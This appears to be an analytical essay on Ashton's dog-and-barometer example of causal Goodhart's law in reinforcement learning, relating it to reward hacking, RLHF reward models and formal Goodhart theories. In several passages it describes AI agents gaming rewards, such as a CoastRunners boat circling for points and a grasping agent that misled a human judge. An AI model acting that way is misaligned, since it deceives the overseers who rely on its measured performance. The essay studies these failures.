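Ashton proposes trying a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It would need to receive the dog's past actions as well as the readings, because a low reading followed by a high one looks the same whether the dog waited or pressed. The library's DQN did not support recurrent networks in 2020. The companion package to Stable-Baselines3 added a recurrent version of PPO in July 2022, but PPO is on-policy like A2C, which had already succeeded without a memory, so we could infer little about DQN if recurrent PPO succeeded too.

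## What the example shows about Goodhart's law

The reward in the dog barometer problem is correct. The dog earns 8 for a walk in the sun without its coat because that is what its designer wants, and the reward doesn't depend on the barometer. The problem arose in the values that DQN learned, in which a high barometer reading became a misleading proxy for a good walk. Most discussions of Goodhart's law in AI are instead about rewards that are themselves faulty proxies for what the designer wants.

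### A correct reward and a faulty one

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual case. Developers have a true objective but train the model on a proxy reward built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that maximize the proxy reward but do worse on the true objective. In Ashton's problem, the reward is the true objective, so there is no gap between them to exploit. Pressing the button is also a poor way to get reward. In the first experiment, DQN's dogs got about half as much by pressing it as A2C's dogs got by waiting.

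*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a typical example of a faulty reward. The experiment trained a legal reasoning model with a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

A small change turns the dog's problem into a case of this kind. Suppose the designer can't observe the weather on the walk and pays the dog by the dial instead. Leaving without a coat on a high reading earns 8, leaving with one on a low reading earns 4, and either mismatch costs 8. In the first experiment, without discounting, the strategies would then be worth:

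| Strategy | Paid by the dial | Paid by the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Press when low, then leave without a coat | 7.50 | 2.06 |
| Wait for a high reading | 7.00 | 4.12 |
| Dress by the barometer | 6.00 | 3.48 |

Pressing is now the best strategy by the designer's measure, though it still leads to the worst walks. A dog that remembered every press and knew the whole causal graph would press anyway, because the button produces the reading that earns the reward. The designer can fix this by rewarding the dog based on the weather instead. DQN already had that reward, so it needs a different fix, such as a memory of the press or the knowledge that the button doesn't affect the weather.

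A designer could also stop DQN from pressing the button by raising the penalty for each press. With the values DQN should have learned in the first experiment, an extra 2 points would make waiting look better. But a designer who knows to add that penalty already has the causal knowledge that the dog lacks, and would need another penalty for every other misleading instrument.

A graphical test from Everitt and Hutter's *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the two versions of the problem. The test uses the paths of arrows that run from an action, through the variable it changes, to the reward. If some path reaches the reward without passing through a later action of the agent, the agent may have a reason to control the variable. If every path from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason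 to influence the variable is to get better information.

When the dial determines the reward, the causal path runs from the button to the reading to the reward. In Ashton's version, the dog's choice of coat comes between the reading and the reward. The dog's only reason to interfere with the dial would be to make it more informative, but pressing the button makes it less informative. A dog that planned correctly would therefore have no incentive to press it.

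Everitt and Hutter study incentives because incentives indicate what very capable agents would do, but they acknowledge that behaviour in practice also depends on the training algorithm and the data. They add in a footnote that all their agents plan with a model of the environment, and that whether agents would tamper with their own beliefs may be a subtler question for agents without one. DQN has no such model, and Ashton's result shows how an agent without one can act against its own interests.

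### Reward models that learn the wrong features

Training a language model can lead to something closer to the dog's error. Developers often train a reward model on human preferences between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a causal graph of what can go wrong. In the graph, some features of an answer affect its true reward and others, such as length or style, don't, but both kinds affect the reward model's prediction.

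The reward model shares the first half of the dog's error. It learns to rely on a feature that accompanies good answers, much as DQN learned to rely on a high reading whatever caused it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this fault in Pearl's notation as learning a relationship from observation when what matters is the effect of do(response) on the true preference.

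The second half is acting on the mistake, which the language model does rather than the reward model. The language model is in the same position as the dog rewarded according to the dial: if long answers score well, writing them is the right response to its reward. The dog also gets a correction from the real weather after every walk, whereas a fixed reward model gets no evidence about whether people liked the longer answers unless developers collect new comparisons.

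How closely the two errors match therefore depends on what counts as the agent. Everitt and Hutter make this point about a case that Ashton offers as a possible example of causal Goodhart. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber built an AI that learned a model of the computer game Doom and sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the real game. If the agent is only the part that chooses actions, the learned model is part of its environment, and exploiting the model's flaws earns it reward. If the agent includes the model, it is acting on its own mistaken picture of the game. By the same reasoning, a language model and its reward model taken together share the dog's error, because the system acts on a learned estimate that its own actions make unreliable.

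The remedies still differ. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs in which two answers differ mainly in one feature that should matter. It also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. Both additions correct the reward, which is unnecessary in the dog example.

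### Ashton's labels

Pressing the button is metric manipulation because it sets the barometer's reading without changing the pressure or the weather. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the regulator acts on a proxy because it doesn't know enough to act on the goal. This example is unusual because nobody gave the dog a proxy to maximize. DQN began using the barometer as one while learning about the goal itself.

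Ashton's other terms fit less well. The name "Campbell-Goodhart" applies Campbell's law to a single-agent problem, although Manheim and Garrabrant classify that law under the adversarial variant. In Ashton's defence, Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody had stated the original laws formally and that their own categories don't match what the originators discussed. They also describe an adversarial case, the cobra effect, as a form of metric manipulation. It is named after a story about colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Similarly, a police officer who leaves a complaint unrecorded manipulates the clearance rate in roughly the way the dog manipulates the dial. The two laws can therefore share a mechanism, but "causal Goodhart" would have been a clearer name for the dog's problem.

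A more interesting disagreement is over whether anyone has to be mistaken for the law to apply. Ashton defines Campbell-Goodhart's law as a causal inference error, in which an agent tries to influence something that is correlated with its goal but doesn't reliably cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart requires no "incorrect understanding of the relationships", yet they later attribute it to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a lack of foresight. Manheim's companion post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls it "always a mistake of understanding".

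Both descriptions make sense if one separates the broken correlation from the bad decision. Someone who holds the needle at "high" as a joke breaks the correlation between dial and weather without being wrong about anything. Ashton's definition is reasonable because it covers the bad decision, which makes the dog lose its reward, but it is narrower than Manheim and Garrabrant's.

Ashton's use of "shared cause" is harder to defend. He writes that the relevant AI failures are mostly of this type, which he describes as a system learning to maximize the metric instead of the programmer's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term to mean setting a third variable that causes both the metric and the goal. An example from Everitt and Hutter shows the difference. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that was meant to win the race instead went round in a small circle, collecting points from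 the same targets and crashing into other boats.

Ashton's best reply is that points and winning normally share a cause, good driving. But a shared-cause intervention would have improved the driving, which the designers would have welcomed. The agent instead found a way to score points without driving well. Ashton also seems to contrast shared cause with causal Goodhart, although shared cause is one of the three forms of causal Goodhart.

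### Whether AI research had already identified the effect

Ashton says that, to his knowledge, AI researchers had not explicitly identified causal Goodhart effects when discussing failures. Garrabrant's early view gives this some support. He introduced the four variants before working on them with Manheim, and at first he couldn't think of a good AI example of the causal one. He thought most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem.

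The idea was already familiar. Manheim's post discussed causal mistakes by AI agents two years before Ashton's paper. *Embedded Agency* (2019), on agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrated causal Goodhart with someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. That example is much like pressing a barometer to make it sunny. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also explained causal Goodhart to AI researchers.

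Everitt and Hutter come closest to refuting Ashton. In August 2019 they used causal diagrams to analyse agents that corrupt the input to their own reward. In one of their real cases, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that a human judge would think it was holding the object. This is metric manipulation, because the agent changed the judge's impression without moving the object. At about the same time, other safety researchers explicitly classified this kind of tampering as causal Goodhart.

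So Ashton's claim is too strong, but these examples don't rule out a narrower one. In the grasping case the judge's impression determined the reward, whereas Ashton produced the effect in a trained agent whose reward was correct. He also produced it in a toy problem, although Manheim had expected such mistakes to appear only in deployed AI systems, because test environments are usually too well specified to show them.

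### The straw-man defence

Ashton's example hides a fact that the dog needs, so a critic could object that the setup is to blame for the failure, not the algorithm. Ashton denies that the problem is a straw man, arguing that hidden variables are almost certain in real applications, that causal effects may last too long for any added history to cover, and that every model of a real problem is wrong to some extent. He also expects the mistake to be common in reinforcement learning because it is common in social science.

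Ashton is right about hidden variables, because someone who applies a standard algorithm to finance, one of the uses he mentions, is unlikely to have measured everything that matters. His abstract claims only that standard algorithms are "not necessarily immune" to the error, and one counterexample is enough to support that claim.

The argument about history is weaker, because the dog's main problem is not knowing its own last action. Any system that chooses an action can record it without an extra sensor or a model of the weather. A better test of Ashton's argument would be a button with lasting effects. If pressing it jammed the needle at "high", and the needle came free with probability 0.05 at each step, the needle would still be stuck after ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A dog that could see only its last ten readings and actions would often mistake a jammed needle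 for high pressure.

Even then, the dog could tell when to be suspicious by storing one bit, which records whether it has pressed the button since it last saw a low reading. A jammed needle can't read low, so a low reading proves that the barometer works again. A memory that keeps the right fact can therefore work even when effects outlast a window of fixed length. The best version of Ashton's argument is that in real applications the designer may not know which fact to keep.

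The comparison with social science adds little. DQN went wrong because its learning method left the walk out of the value it assigned to the press, and there is no reason to think governments make mistakes in the same way.

### Later uses and formal theories

Later authors have cited the paper mainly as an illustration. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) credit Ashton with showing by example that reinforcement learning can be susceptible to Goodhart's law. To study faulty rewards, they generated many small environments, gave each a true reward, and made proxies by mixing it in varying proportions with a second, random reward. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and measured how well the resulting policies did on the true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

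The dog's error cannot explain any of these drops, because Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates policies from a complete description of the environment, without hidden state or misleading experience. They explain the drops by the angle between the two rewards, which is zero when both rank all policies in the same order. In the dog's problem the reward and the goal are identical, so the angle is zero and their theory does not explain why the dog goes wrong. Their definition also requires performance to improve before it declines. Ashton reports only the final strategies, so it is unclear whether DQN's dogs ever did better earlier in training.

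Ashton also co-authored *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction to the problem of extending concepts to new situations. It cites the barometer paper once, for problems in which the link between a measure and the desired behaviour breaks. Elsewhere it describes a hypothetical AI that is tasked with reducing carbon dioxide and interferes with the sensors that measure it. This AI also tampers with an instrument, but the instrument determines its reward, as the dial does in one version of the dog's problem.

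In a later post for the research organization Convergence Analysis, Mateusz defines Goodhart failure, which Ashton leaves informal. Under this definition, a failure occurs when an intervention changes the target less well than expected and the agent, on learning this, sees that it should have intervened differently. Mateusz sorts the causes into errors about structure (which variables affect which), function (how they do so) and randomness (the probabilities of chance events). Pressing the barometer is an error about structure, because no causal path leads from the button to the weather.

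This typology traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causes, which supports Ashton's view of Goodhart's law as an inference error. For simplicity, it assumes that the agent learns only by observation and intervenes later. But DQN pressed the button while it was learning, and the typology doesn't explain why the disappointing walks didn't correct it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define how bad the effect is. They write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and represent optimization by looking only at cases where M exceeds a threshold m, which they then raise. There are four possible outcomes:

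- No Goodhart: the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the expected goal stays below some limit short of its maximum.
- Strong: the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The outcome is benign when G and ξ are normally distributed and G varies more. If they are independent, with variances of 2 and 1, the expected goal grows roughly as two thirds of m, even though the correlation between goal and proxy shrinks to zero. The outcome can be strong when extreme values of ξ are much more common than extreme values of G and tend to occur when G is small.

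Ashton has no such scale, but this one measures only selection, which is like waiting for a high reading, and leaves out interventions such as pressing the button. The workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, distinguishes three causal structures in which a model that ignores the causes ends up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. The dog's problem most resembles the classic one, a confounding factor, because air pressure is the hidden cause of both the reading and the weather.
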